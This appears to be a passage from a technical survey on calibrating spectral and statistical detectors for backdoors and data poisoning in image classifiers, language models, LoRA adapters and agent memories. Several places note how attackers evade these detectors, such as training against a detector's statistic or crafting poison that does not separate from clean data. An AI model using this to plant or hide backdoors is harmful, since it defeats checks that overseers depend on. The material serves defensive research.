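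Researchers interpret the resulting outliers according to what they are looking for. *SCRUB-FL* treats a dominant direction as a sign of a trigger. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) treats outliers as structured directions that matter for the model's task. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* associates spikes in a language model's activations with unfamiliar inputs and with contexts that lead it to hallucinate. An outlier is compatible with all three readings because the spiked model describes the shape of the spectrum but does not specify what causes an outlier.

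### Random layers

Outliers can appear without any learning. Benigni and Péché (2022), in *Largest Eigenvalues of the Conjugate Kernel of Single-Layered Neural Networks*, studied a layer that multiplies random inputs by random weights and applies a function f to each result. If f has no linear component and the features have variance 1, the largest eigenvalue converges to

(1 + h)(1 + c/h) when h > √c,

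and to the bulk edge otherwise. This is the formula for an ordinary spike, but here h comes from the layer itself:

h = κ · (½ · average of f″)² · (number of features / number of inputs).

The average of f″ measures how strongly f curves. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the squared variance, and κ is the kurtosis of the weights or the inputs, whichever is larger, minus 1. This makes κ equal to 2 for Gaussian numbers and 0 for numbers that are always ±1.

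With f(x) = (x² − 1)/√2, 500 Gaussian inputs, 500 features and 5,000 examples, h is 1 and the largest eigenvalue is near 2.20, well above the edge at 1.73. Neither the inputs nor the weights contain any structure. The outlier arises because some input vectors are longer than others by chance, and a longer vector raises the average of all 500 features at once. Random differences in the weights have a similar effect, but a defender can remove that effect by subtracting each feature's mean.

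The theorem requires a very smooth f, which excludes ReLU, the popular function that replaces negative numbers with zero. But longer inputs also raise ReLU's average output, so the same mechanism applies.

Benigni and Péché prove that no eigenvalue separates from the bulk if the average curvature is zero, as it is for functions with f(−x) = −f(x). But the bulk may be wider than the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts for white noise. A linear random layer with as many outputs as inputs turns white inputs into features whose population eigenvalues range from about 0 to 4. The white-noise threshold of 1.747 would flag such a layer every time, even though its spectrum has no outliers.

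### Triggers that occur naturally

Even a good model of clean data may not remove the difficulty, because natural features can act like backdoor triggers. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, without changing the labels. The trained model then tended to classify images as cats when a hat was added. An unpoisoned collection of photographs might well include cats in hats. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could push an ordinary ImageNet model towards the answer "tennis ball", without any change to the training data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) argues that most kinds of injected backdoor have natural counterparts in models trained on clean data.

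Whether an example is poison depends on who put it there and why. If an attacker and an honest collector could have produced the same data set, no statistic computed from the data can distinguish the two cases. As Khaddaj and colleagues point out, every defence therefore depends on an assumption. Spectral methods assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the representation, and an attacker who knows this can design poison that does not separate from the clean examples.

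### Evidence that could identify poison

A clean reference lets the defender directly estimate the spectrum without poison. It can supply a threshold, or a covariance matrix for whitening the suspect data. It has to resemble the data under test, and even similar classes can differ a great deal. The largest eigenvalue for clean bird data is 38% higher than for clean cat data, if the table lists singular values of the centred matrix.

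*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a detector that measures how strongly fine-tuning changed a language model's response to each token, a word or piece of a word. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78, because fine-tuning tends to amplify directions already present in the base model. Khilar solved this problem by scoring each token against a handful of clean fine-tuned models, and the top-ranked token then belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. But when the clean models under test came from a different training recipe than the reference models, the detector flagged two of six until Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size. An attacker who controlled training and penalised the detector's statistic evaded it entirely without weakening the backdoor.

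Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) found in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* that classes with strong features of their own can produce extreme detection scores even in models without a backdoor. Their method takes a small set of clean examples from each class and penalises directions that resemble them, so that a high score has to come from something other than the class's normal features.

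A defender could treat a covariance matrix in the same way, by removing the directions in which clean data vary most and testing the rest. In the running example, 500 examples are enough to span the whole space, so removing every direction that clean examples span would leave nothing to test. Removing only a few directions leaves some benign outliers and also removes any poison that lies along those directions.

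Inspecting the examples that lie far out along the leading direction requires the training data and someone or something able to recognise poison. Inspection works well for a crude patch on a mislabelled image, but badly for poison that looks natural, such as a cat in a hat. *Signature in Code Backdoor Detection, how far are we?* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people found only 4.45% of the poisoned examples in a set of computer code. The poison may also lie along a lower-ranked direction. The paper notes earlier evidence that, for code, scores based on ten or more directions work better than scores based on one. In two thirds of the attack scenarios it tested, the commonly used settings were not the best.

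The scores can fail even when the outlier is at its strongest. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with poison in 1%, 5% and 10% of the full training set, all of it in one class. The chance that a random poisoned image scored higher than a random clean one was 93%, 81% and 55% respectively, where 50% is guessing. At the 10% rate, poison made up half of the target class, which maximizes the factor ε(1 − ε) in the spike strength. But the class mean then lies midway between the poisoned and clean groups, so both are equally far from it along δ and get similar scores.

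Tamang also ran a second detector, which splits each class into two clusters and flags the smaller one if it contains at most 35% of the class. On CIFAR-10 without poison, it flagged about 3% of the images in two of five runs and none in the other three. A distinct group of examples behind an outlier therefore doesn't prove an attack.

Retraining the model without the flagged examples can help show whether they are poison or a natural subgroup. Removing a natural subgroup should make the model worse on new examples of the same kind, whereas removing poison should hardly change its accuracy on clean data. The comparison requires a second training run and a clean test set that includes the subgroup. It can mislead if the attacker used correctly labelled images, because removing those may also lower accuracy on clean data. Checking directly whether the backdoor is gone requires knowing the trigger,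 which the defender usually does not.

Khaddaj and colleagues define the strength of a feature as the change in a model's output on examples with that feature when the model is retrained with one more such example. To illustrate the definition, they trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, so their method flags the examples with the strongest feature. If a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, the method flags examples with that feature instead. They accept this, arguing that the natural feature would itself make a more effective trigger.

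### When poison dominates the spectrum

Benign outliers matter less when the poison is plentiful and far from the clean examples. In the table from Tran and colleagues, poison raised the leading value for cats from 1,017 to 1,884, while the highest clean value in either class was 1,194. A defender who knew roughly what clean spectra look like would have good reason to suspect the poisoned classes without using the Tracy–Widom law. The leading direction also helped identify the poisoned images. When the poison amounted to 10% of the clean class, removing the images that scored highest along this direction left at most 7 of the 500 poisoned ones in any run in the paper's main table. When the target was the merged class of cats and dogs, which should have benign outliers of its own, no poisoned images remained in any run.

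This advantage depends on the number of poisoned images. For the birds, the variance along the poison's direction was about 473, roughly 90 of which would have been there without the poison. The strongest clean direction had a variance of 285. If the shift stayed the same, 250 poisoned images would give a variance of about 300, hardly more than the clean direction. With 125, the variance would be only about 200, and the leading eigenvector would mostly reflect differences among clean birds.

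Hayase and colleagues observed a failure in this range, with a one-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10. With 64 to 256 poisoned images, filtering along the leading direction discarded clean images instead, and the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. At 125 poisoned images, the undefended model misclassified 63% of the test images with the trigger. With 512 or more, the filter removed the backdoor completely.

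## How thresholds are set in practice

Few published spectral detectors set their thresholds from a target false-alarm rate. Some remove a fixed quota of examples without testing whether the data are poisoned. Others compare an eigenvalue with a constant that the designer chose by hand or tuned on data. A defender who wants a stated false-alarm rate without assuming white noise can compare the suspect data with shuffled copies of the same data, with a clean reference sample, or with many clean data sets, but each comparison tests a different null hypothesis.

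### Removal quotas

The method by Tran and colleagues requires the user to supply k, an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples in a class. It then removes the 1.5 × k highest-scoring examples from every class and retrains the network. With k = 250 on CIFAR-10, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. If all the poison is in one class, at least 3,500 of the 3,750 removed images are clean.

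In the paper's main table, removal and retraining never lowered accuracy on ordinary test images by more than 0.3 percentage points. A user who cares only about the finished model may therefore see no need for an alarm. But a clean class loses as many images as a poisoned one, and the user never learns whether anyone attacked the data. In a clean class, the method removes the highest-scoring images, which are the ones most unlike the rest along the leading direction, so a rare natural subgroup could lose most of its images with little effect on average accuracy.

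The quota also depends on a good guess of the number of poisoned images. If the user sets k to 250 and the class contains 500 poisoned images, at least 125 remain after removal. That was enough for a working backdoor in the one-pixel attack that Hayase and colleagues tested.

In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) reviewed nine earlier methods for finding poisoned examples. They found that six, including those of Tran and Hayase, need a manually chosen threshold, while the other three need clean data.

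### Choosing the target class

SPECTRE, the defence by Hayase and colleagues, also removes 1.5k examples, but only from the class it considers most likely to be the target. It first reduces the representations to their d leading directions, estimates the mean and covariance of the clean examples with methods that tolerate some poison, and whitens the data. Whitening rescales the data so that the estimated clean covariance becomes the identity matrix. This shrinks directions in which clean images vary a lot and makes poison stand out in directions in which they vary little.

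To choose the class, SPECTRE repeats the following steps for every class and for a range of values of d:

1. Set aside the 1.5k most suspicious examples.
2. Whiten all the examples with the covariance of those that remain.
3. Compute the average outlier score of all the examples.

The class with the highest average at any d is the presumed target. Written in terms of the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d of the whitened covariance matrix, the average score is

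Σ wⱼλⱼ / Σ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(4(λⱼ − 1)/(λ₁ − 1)).

The largest eigenvalue has a weight of e⁴, about 55, while an eigenvalue of 1 has a weight of 1. The score is therefore a softened version of the largest eigenvalue, and it also responds when the poison spreads over several directions.

Hayase and colleagues report that this procedure found the right class in every attack that succeeded on more than a third of the triggered test images. The next table shows how many poisoned images SPECTRE and the earlier method each removed in the one-pixel attack, and the attack's success rate after retraining.

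| Poisoned images | Success without defence | Removed, Tran | Success after, Tran | Removed, SPECTRE | Success after, SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 94% | 471 | 0.4% | 500 | 0% |
| 250 | 89% | 103 | 88% | 249 | 0.1% |
| 125 | 63% | 0 | 83% | 122 | 0% |
| 62 | 33% | 0 | 52% | 59 | 0% |
| 31 | 8% | 0 | 2% | 30 | 0% |
| 15 | 0.1% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |

With 15 poisoned images, neither method found any of them, but the attack also failed. Whitening accounts for much of the improvement. In tests by Hayase and colleagues with 125 poisoned images, SPECTRE removed none without whitening, 51 when whitening used the ordinary covariance, and 124 when it used the robust covariance estimate.

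Results varied more for other pairs of classes. When the attacker divided 125 poisoned images among three one-pixel triggers, SPECTRE removed only one of these images for one pair, and the attack still succeeded on 67% of test images carrying all three pixels. For two other pairs, SPECTRE removed none.

SPECTRE always selects the class with the highest score out of ten, so its selection can't serve as an alarm. Even on a clean data set, it would select a class and remove 1.5k images from it. A fixed cutoff for the score would be hard to choose. The target's score was around 100 with 500 poisoned images from one attack, but only around 1.5 with 31 from another. Clean data can also reach 1.5, because the procedure measures all the examples against a covariance estimated without the most extreme ones. For instance, if a clean class is Gaussian and d is 1, setting aside the 375 most extreme of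 5,000 examples leaves a variance of 0.69, so the average score is 1.46. An alarm threshold would have to come from running the whole procedure on clean classes.

### Stopping rules in robust filters

The robust estimates in SPECTRE come from filters by Ilias Diakonikolas and colleagues, which have a stopping rule based on the largest eigenvalue. The filter for the mean is designed for clean data with variance 1 in every direction. It finds the eigenvalue of the covariance matrix that differs most from 1. If the difference is at most a constant times ε ln(1/ε), where ε is the assumed poisoned fraction, the filter stops and returns the mean. Otherwise it removes the examples that lie farther out along the corresponding eigenvector than expected for Gaussian data, and starts again.

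This threshold limits the error in the mean, not the rate of false alarms. Poison with fraction ε and shift length |δ| moves the mean by ε|δ| and adds about ε|δ|² to the variance. If ε is 0.05, then ε ln(1/ε) is 0.15, and poison that adds 0.15 to the variance moves the mean by less than 0.09, so the filter can safely leave it in.

In the running example, the rule would not work as intended. The largest eigenvalue of pure noise is 0.73 above 1, nearly five times the allowance if the constant is 1. The supporting theorem avoids this problem by requiring far more examples, about p/ε² ignoring constants and logarithms, or 200,000 for 500 features. The bulk edge is then only 0.10 above 1 and the Tracy–Widom scale is below 0.001, so the threshold is dozens of scales above the largest eigenvalue expected from noise.

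The covariance filter needs still more data because it tests for unusual variance in products of pairs of features. With 100 features there are 5,050 products (including squares), more than the 5,000 images in a CIFAR-10 class. For that many independent features the Marchenko–Pastur edge would be about 4, so a large value is weak evidence of poison. Hayase and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few examples for the guarantee at full width, so they reduce the number of dimensions. The theorem does not cover the reduced data either, because at d = 60 and ε = 0.05 it would require on the order of a million examples.

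### A fitted noise law with tuned cutoffs

Mishra (2025), in *Spectral Sentinel*, brings random matrix theory directly into the decision rule. The setting is federated learning, in which many clients train a shared model by sending gradients, or proposed updates, computed on their own data. Some clients may be attackers. The detector places the gradients in a table with one row per client, computes the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, and fits a Marchenko–Pastur law to them. It raises an alarm in either of two cases:

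- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions, exceeds a cutoff.
- More than f eigenvalues lie above the fitted edge by a set multiple of the noise variance, where f is the number of attackers that the system allows for.

The justification for using the Marchenko–Pastur law is weak. Mishra's theorem states that honest gradients follow the law whenever each coordinate has bounded variance. This fails if every honest gradient is the same fixed vector multiplied by a random number, because the variances are bounded but the covariance matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, not a Marchenko–Pastur bulk. The usual law requires independent entries with equal variances, as Mishra's own definition states, and gradients from honest clients training the same model are plausibly correlated. The printed algorithm also does not subtract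 the average gradient, so the direction on which the clients agree can produce an outlier.

A smaller problem is that the definition gives the ratio in the law as n/d, for n clients and d parameters, but the correct ratio for this matrix is d/n. With 50 clients and 25 million parameters, this error misplaces the bulk by a factor of 500,000. It does no harm if the program fits the variance to the non-zero eigenvalues, because the fitted variance then compensates for this factor.

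The rule for counting outliers has a more serious flaw. If f attackers change f rows of the table, they can push at most f eigenvalues above the largest honest one. So if the honest gradients followed the law and stayed below the cutoff, the count could never exceed f, and this part of the test would never raise an alarm. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would then have to detect the attack, but it responds weakly to outliers. Fifty clients give at most 50 non-zero eigenvalues, and moving one out of the bulk changes the cumulative distribution by only 2%.

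Mishra nonetheless reports detecting 96% to 98% of attackers, with 2.0% false positives whether attackers made up 10% or 49% of the clients. The cutoffs were tuned by cross-validation on honest clients, which probably explains the low false-positive rate better than the Marchenko–Pastur law does. In effect, the null hypothesis is that the gradients resemble those of the clients used for tuning. Detection fell to 73% when attackers coordinated on a few directions, the case closest to a spike.

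### Shuffling and sign flips

A defender can also make a null data set from the suspect data. In 1965, the psychologist John Horn proposed comparing observed eigenvalues with those of random data, a method known as parallel analysis. In the version common today, the analyst shuffles each feature's values independently across the examples and recomputes the largest eigenvalue. Shuffling preserves each feature's distribution but removes the dependence between features. If the largest observed eigenvalue exceeds those of all 99 shuffled copies, its p-value is 1/100. The null hypothesis is that the features are independent.

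David Hong, Yue Sheng and Edgar Dobriban proposed random sign flips in 2020 for noise whose variance differs from entry to entry. After centring the data, the analyst multiplies every entry by +1 or −1 at random. This keeps each entry's magnitude in place, so it preserves the lengths of the examples and the variances of the features. The null hypothesis is that the entries are independent and symmetric around zero, with variances that may differ.

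The last two columns of the next table give the approximate largest eigenvalue after applying each method to clean classes of the running example's size. A method works as a calibration for a class if its value matches the one in the second column.

| Clean class | Largest eigenvalue | After shuffling | After sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Feature variances 0.9 and 1.1 | 1.78 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
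| Squared lengths 0.8 and 1.2 | 1.75 | 1.73 | 1.75 |
| Every image twice | 2.09 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Natural subgroup, h = 5.7, spread over all features | 6.82 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Natural subgroup, h = 5.7, in one feature | 6.82 | 6.82 | 6.82 |

Both methods correct for unequal variances without estimating them, but both flag the duplicates and the widespread subgroup. Any correlation between features counts as a departure from the null, whatever its cause. Both methods would almost certainly flag the clean birds and cats from Tran's experiments, because the leading eigenvalue of each class lies dozens of Tracy–Widom scales above the second. The bootstrap by Dörnemann and Lopes, which simulates noise from fitted population eigenvalues, allows for correlated features but not for a clean spike above the critical strength.

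The last row of the table shows the opposite failure. A subgroup that differs in a single feature raises that feature's variance, and the increase remains after both treatments. Poison confined to one feature would go undetected in the same way, however strong it was, although a simple comparison of feature variances would detect it.

Strong structure can also hide weaker structure. The subgroup with h = 5.7 raises the average feature variance by 1.1%, and shuffling preserves this increase. A 1% threshold computed from the shuffled copies would be about 1.767 instead of 1.747, so the poison's limiting eigenvalue of 1.761 would fall below it. The analyst can avoid this by removing the subgroup's direction and then shuffling again.

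A low false-alarm rate requires many copies, since a p-value of one in a million takes 999,999 of them. A shortcut is to estimate the mean and standard deviation of the largest eigenvalue from fewer copies and assume that the tail has the Tracy–Widom shape. With 100 copies, the estimated standard deviation is off by about 7%. This hardly matters at a 5% false-alarm rate, but at a target of one in a million the true rate could easily be four times too high or too low. With 10,000 copies, the error in the rate at that target is around 15%.

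### Correlation traps in trained weights

Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, use shuffling differently, to look for overfitting in the weight matrices of trained networks without access to any data. They shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix, fit a Marchenko–Pastur law to the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix, and count the eigenvalues that exceed the fitted edge by more than a Tracy–Widom margin. They call these outliers correlation traps, an idea they credit to a 2025 paper by Martin and Christopher Hinrichs.

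This test examines only the shuffled matrix, whereas parallel analysis compares the original matrix with shuffled ones. The test's null hypothesis is that the shuffled weights resemble well-behaved independent noise. Shuffling removes the large eigenvalues that come from learned features, because they depend on how the weights are arranged, but it also removes any backdoor that depends on the arrangement.

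Shuffling a weight matrix preserves the distribution of its weights. As with heavy-tailed data, a single entry can create a spectral outlier if its size in standard deviations exceeds the fourth root of the number of entries, which is about 14 for a 200 × 200 matrix. Prakash and Martin found that several moderately large weights were usually responsible. In a matrix of this size, a mean weight more than 1/14 of a standard deviation from zero also creates an outlier after shuffling, even when no entry is unusual, unless the analyst subtracts the mean first.

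They trained a small network on 1,000 handwritten digits for ten million steps, far longer than usual. Its accuracy on new digits rose and then fell, while its accuracy on the training digits stayed perfect. Traps appeared only during the decline, when the first layer had 7.5 on average. Two transformer models, one trained on modular addition and one on a synthetic reasoning task, behaved similarly.

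The test has no stated false-alarm rate. If the margin is one Tracy–Widom scale above the centre, Johnstone's rule of thumb implies that noise would exceed it in about 5% of matrices. Traps may also be harmless, so Prakash and Martin test a trap by replacing it with a random vector and measuring how much the model's outputs change on random inputs. They find many traps in two open-weight language models from OpenAI, but treat this as a screening result, not proof of harmful overfitting. For a defender looking for poison, a trap is mainly a sign of unusual weights.

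### Whitening with a clean reference sample

With a clean reference sample, a detector can test whether the covariance has changed instead of testing for any correlation. Let S₁ be the covariance matrix of the n₁ suspect examples and S₂ that of n₂ clean ones. Whitening the suspect data with S₂ gives a covariance matrix with the same eigenvalues as S₂⁻¹S₁, which statisticians call an F-matrix. The null hypothesis is that the suspect and reference data have the same true covariance. If it holds and both samples are Gaussian, the distribution of these eigenvalues does not depend on that covariance, so natural correlations and unequal variances cancel.

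The bulk edge is no longer (1 + √c)², however. With c₁ = p/n₁ and c₂ = p/n₂, where c₂ is less than 1, it is

[ (1 + √(c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂)) / (1 − c₂) ]².

The edge is higher because the reference sample is also noisy. With 5,000 reference examples and 500 features, the smallest eigenvalue of S₂ is about 0.47 even if the true variance is 1 in every direction. Whitening divides by this value, which more than doubles the suspect data's variance along the corresponding eigenvector.

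In 2008 Johnstone proved that the Tracy–Widom law still applies if one takes the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue λ₁. Define two angles by

sin²(γ/2) = (p − ½)/(n₁ + n₂ − 1) and sin²(φ/2) = (n₁ − ½)/(n₁ + n₂ − 1).

For n₁ and n₂ both at least p, the quantity ln(n₁λ₁/n₂) then has the following centre and scale:

μ = 2 ln tan((γ + φ)/2) and σ³ = 16 / [(n₁ + n₂ − 1)² sin²(γ + φ) sin γ sin φ].

The threshold for λ₁ is (n₂/n₁) exp(μ + sσ), where s is the same Tracy–Widom score as before. The next table gives the results for the running example.

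| Clean reference examples | Bulk edge | 1% threshold | Critical strength | Limiting eigenvalue of the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.545 | 2.584 | 0.60 | at the edge |
| 50,000 | 1.805 | 1.821 | 0.34 | 1.822 |
| 500,000 | 1.740 | 1.754 | 0.32 | 1.767 |
| Covariance known exactly | 1.732 | 1.747 | 0.32 | 1.761 |

A defender who whitened with 5,000 or 50,000 reference examples and kept the ordinary threshold of 1.747 would flag almost every clean class. Even with 500,000 examples, a nominal 1% test would have a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

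The correct threshold restores the false-alarm rate but does not recover the lost power. With a reference sample as large as the suspect class, the critical strength nearly doubles, and the poison in the running example no longer produces an outlier. With ten times as many reference examples, the poison's limiting eigenvalue is almost exactly at the 1% threshold, so the test would miss it about half the time.

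The problem is much worse for wide representations. With the 4,096 features of SPECTRE's experiments and 5,000 examples in each sample, the edge is at about 120. Reducing the data to 50 features lowers the edge to 1.33, but the test can then find only poison that lies largely within those 50 directions. The defender must also choose those directions without looking at the suspect data, for example from a separate clean sample. Otherwise they will tend to be directions in which the suspect data vary by chance, and the threshold will be too low.

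### Ranking against clean data sets

The most direct calibration runs the detector on clean data sets and ranks the suspect's score among the results. Suppose the defender has m clean scores. The p-value is

(1 + number of clean scores at least as high as the suspect's) / (m + 1).

This approach, which statisticians call conformal, needs no formula for the distribution of the largest eigenvalue and works equally well for any other score. The clean data may have outliers, correlations and duplicates, as long as the suspect data would have the same kind of structure if it were clean.

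The key condition is exchangeability, meaning that reordering the data sets does not change their joint distribution. If the suspect is clean and exchangeable with the m clean data sets, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m + 1, so the probability of a p-value of α or less is at most α. The null hypothesis, that the suspect came from the same process as the clean data sets, is the closest of the nulls in this section to "not poisoned".

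With m clean data sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). A 1% test therefore needs at least 99 clean data sets, and a test at one in a million needs 999,999. Such low false-alarm rates matter most to a defender who tests many classes. CIFAR-10 offers only nine other classes for comparison, so the p-value cannot fall below 10%, and classes as different as cats and birds are hardly exchangeable. If the score uses the features of a network trained on the data, each clean data set also requires a separate training run.

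The guaranteed false-alarm rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 clean scores, a 1% test raises an alarm when the suspect score exceeds the highest of them. If that highest score is low, the defender will see too many false alarms for as long as they use it as the threshold. For 90% of calibration sets, the long-run false-alarm rate is between 0.05% and 3%. For a 5% test with 99 scores, the range is 2% to 9%.

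*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) calibrates a detector for backdoored image classifiers. The detector adds random noise to one image from each class and measures how often the model gives the noisy images its most common label. A backdoor tends to raise this score because many noisy images fall into the target class. The defender lacks the original training data, so the clean scores used for calibration come from a few "shadow" models, which have the same architecture as the model under test but are trained on a limited clean sample.

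The shadow models are not exchangeable with the model under test, which has seen more data. Xiang and colleagues instead assume that shadow models tend to have higher scores than properly trained clean models. Under this assumption the test is cautious, and they prove a bound on its false-alarm rate. To recover some power, they let the user discard up to about a fifth of the shadow scores, starting with the highest, but this makes the bound much weaker. With 100 shadow models, a nominal 5% test and 20 discarded scores, the bound on the average false-alarm rate is 25%. They observed rates of 0%, 0%, 6% and 10% on four image collections.

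*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal ideas to data sets. It assumes that clean examples are exchangeable and that the source of the data was clean at some earlier time. Exchangeability is weaker than independence, but it can fail without any tampering. For example, if a website changes its camera or its audience, this year's pictures are not exchangeable with last year's.

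### Clean models trained in another way

Khilar set the detector's threshold at the highest score among clean models held out from the rest of the calibration. The first tests, in which all the clean models had the same training recipe, produced no false alarms. A later test produced two false alarms among six clean fine-tuned language models, which shows how easily a change in training can upset such a calibration.

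The two false alarms came from clean models trained at a quarter of the original learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. They scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Their weights had changed by a different amount than the calibration models' weights, so the two groups were not exchangeable. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes, both false alarms disappeared, and the detector still flagged every backdoored model in that experiment.

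The correction works for a difference that Khilar knew about, but a different optimiser, task or number of training steps could shift the score in ways that rescaling does not remove. Six clean models are also too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, because a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 39% would still flag none of the six in about 5% of trials. For one of the other model families, the threshold came from a single held-out clean model, so an exchangeable clean model would exceed it half the time.

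A defender who does not know how a suspect model was trained can calibrate the threshold on clean models from several training recipes. If one recipe produces higher scores than the rest, it will largely determine the threshold, and the test will lose power against backdoored models trained with the other recipes. A defender who knows the recipe can avoid this loss by training the clean models the same way.

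## Many tests and rare poisoning

A test with the right false-alarm rate can still produce alarms that are nearly all false. This happens when a defender scans many classes, layers or models and few of them contain poison.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose one data set in 1,000 contains poison, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power. In a scan of 100,000 data sets, 100 contain poison, and the test flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean ones, which is 4,995. About 2% of the 5,090 alarms are real.

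Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds:

odds of poison after an alarm = odds before × (power / α).

Here the odds before the alarm are 1 to 999 and the ratio is 19, so the odds after it are 19 to 999. Raising the power hardly helps, because power cannot exceed 100%, but lowering α helps a great deal. For half the alarms to be real, α has to be about as small as the poisoned share of the data sets.

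*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) gives a similar calculation for a detector that examines records of AI agents' behaviour. When tested on equal numbers of clean and backdoored records, about 93% of its alarms were real. In a service with 10,000 sessions a day, 1% of them backdoored, it would catch 93 of the 100 backdoored sessions but also flag about 703 clean ones, so only 12% of its alarms would be real.

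### A test set that is half poisoned

The same problem affects the detector in *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026). LoRA adapters are small files that customise a large language model by adding a low-rank change to its weights. The detector computes five statistics of an adapter's weights, such as the largest singular value's share of the total, compares them with those of clean adapters, and combines them into one score. The benchmark had 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, and the paper reports 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives.

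In a test set of 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters, the detector flagged one clean adapter and 48 poisoned ones, so 98% of its alarms were real. With the same error rates on a public hub where one adapter in 1,000 is poisoned, fewer than 5% of its alarms would be real.

One false alarm in 50 is also weak evidence about the false-alarm rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05% to 10.6%, so the share of alarms that are real on such a hub could be anywhere from 1% to 65%. A later version of the paper reports perfect separation on three families of models, but it would take about 3,000 clean adapters without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000.

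The clean test adapters were also trained on four of the eight data sets used for the clean reference adapters, and all had the same rank, the setting that controls an adapter's size. Adapters on a real hub vary much more. The detection rate may not carry over either. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) studied another base model and found that measures of singular value concentration separated clean from poisoned adapters little better than chance, while the overall size of the weight changes worked much better.

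### Correcting for many tests

If a defender runs m tests on clean data, each at level α, the expected number of false alarms is mα. With the Bonferroni correction, the defender runs each test at level α/m instead. The probability of any false alarm is then at most α, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

The table shows the effect of this in the running example when the overall false-alarm rate is 5%. The last column uses the normal approximation for the outlier, which agrees closely with the earlier power curve.

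| Tests m | Rate per test | Score s | Threshold for λ₁ | Spike strength for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.98 | 1.739 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.42 | 1.749 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 3.61 | 1.758 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 4.66 | 1.766 | 0.50 |
| 50,000 | One in a million | 6.26 | 1.777 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | One in 20 million | 7.36 | 1.785 | 0.54 |

The threshold rises slowly because the tail of the Tracy–Widom law falls like exp(−(2/3)s^(3/2)). Setting this equal to α/m and solving for s gives

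s ≈ [ (3/2) ln(m/α) ]^(2/3),

so for a large number of tests the score grows only like (log m)^(2/3). The approximation is somewhat too high, giving 7.5 instead of 6.26 for 50,000 tests, because it leaves out the factor s^(−3/4) in front of the exponential. *The right tail exponent of the Tracy-Widom-β distribution* (2011) contains a proof of that power.

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to one in a million therefore raises the required spike strength from about 0.45 to 0.52 (0.43 to 0.48 in the leading-order calculation). For poison with a shift of length 3, detection then requires about 310 poisoned examples instead of 260. But if one class in 1,000 contains poison of that strength, the share of alarms that are real rises from 2% to 99.9%.

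Bonferroni's guarantee is stricter than some defenders need. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed controlling the expected share of false alarms among all alarms instead. Their procedure sorts the p-values and flags the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which the kth p-value is at most kα/m. It helps when many data sets contain poison, but with one poisoned set in 1,000 tests, k is rarely more than 1 or 2, so the threshold is almost the same as Bonferroni's.

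### When the null is wrong

A very strict threshold limits false alarms with little loss of sensitivity only if the null hypothesis describes the clean data. In the earlier example with feature variances of 0.9 and 1.1, the bulk edge lies just above the one-in-a-million threshold, so a test at that threshold still flags about a quarter of clean classes. If one class in 1,000 contains poison, fewer than one alarm in 200 is real, even if the test catches all the poison. By comparison, when the null hypothesis holds, choosing α = 5% instead of 1% produces only five times as many false alarms.

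If the null fails for even a few clean classes, that limits how much a stricter threshold can help. Suppose that 99% of clean classes are white noise, while the other 1% contain a natural subgroup strong enough to trigger the alarm at any reasonable α. Lowering α from 5% to one in a million raises the share of alarms that are real from 1.6% to only 8.7%. Lowering it further gains almost nothing, because nearly all the remaining false alarms come from the subgroups.

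Lelle set the threshold for detecting poisoned adapters at the highest score among four clean adapters of rank 16. It separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly at that rank, but it flagged all three clean adapters of rank 32 and missed all three poisoned ones of rank 8. A defender can read the rank from the adapter's settings file and calibrate for it, as Lelle recommends. But four clean adapters are very few even at the right rank, because a fifth from the same process would have a one-in-five chance of scoring higher than all of them.

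*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) reports a larger error in a detector for poisoned memories in AI agents. The original false-positive rate came from sessions with poisoned memories in which a defence had stopped the attack. In a follow-up, the detector flagged 41% of 4,160 ordinary sessions across 13 models.

### Layers and checkpoints

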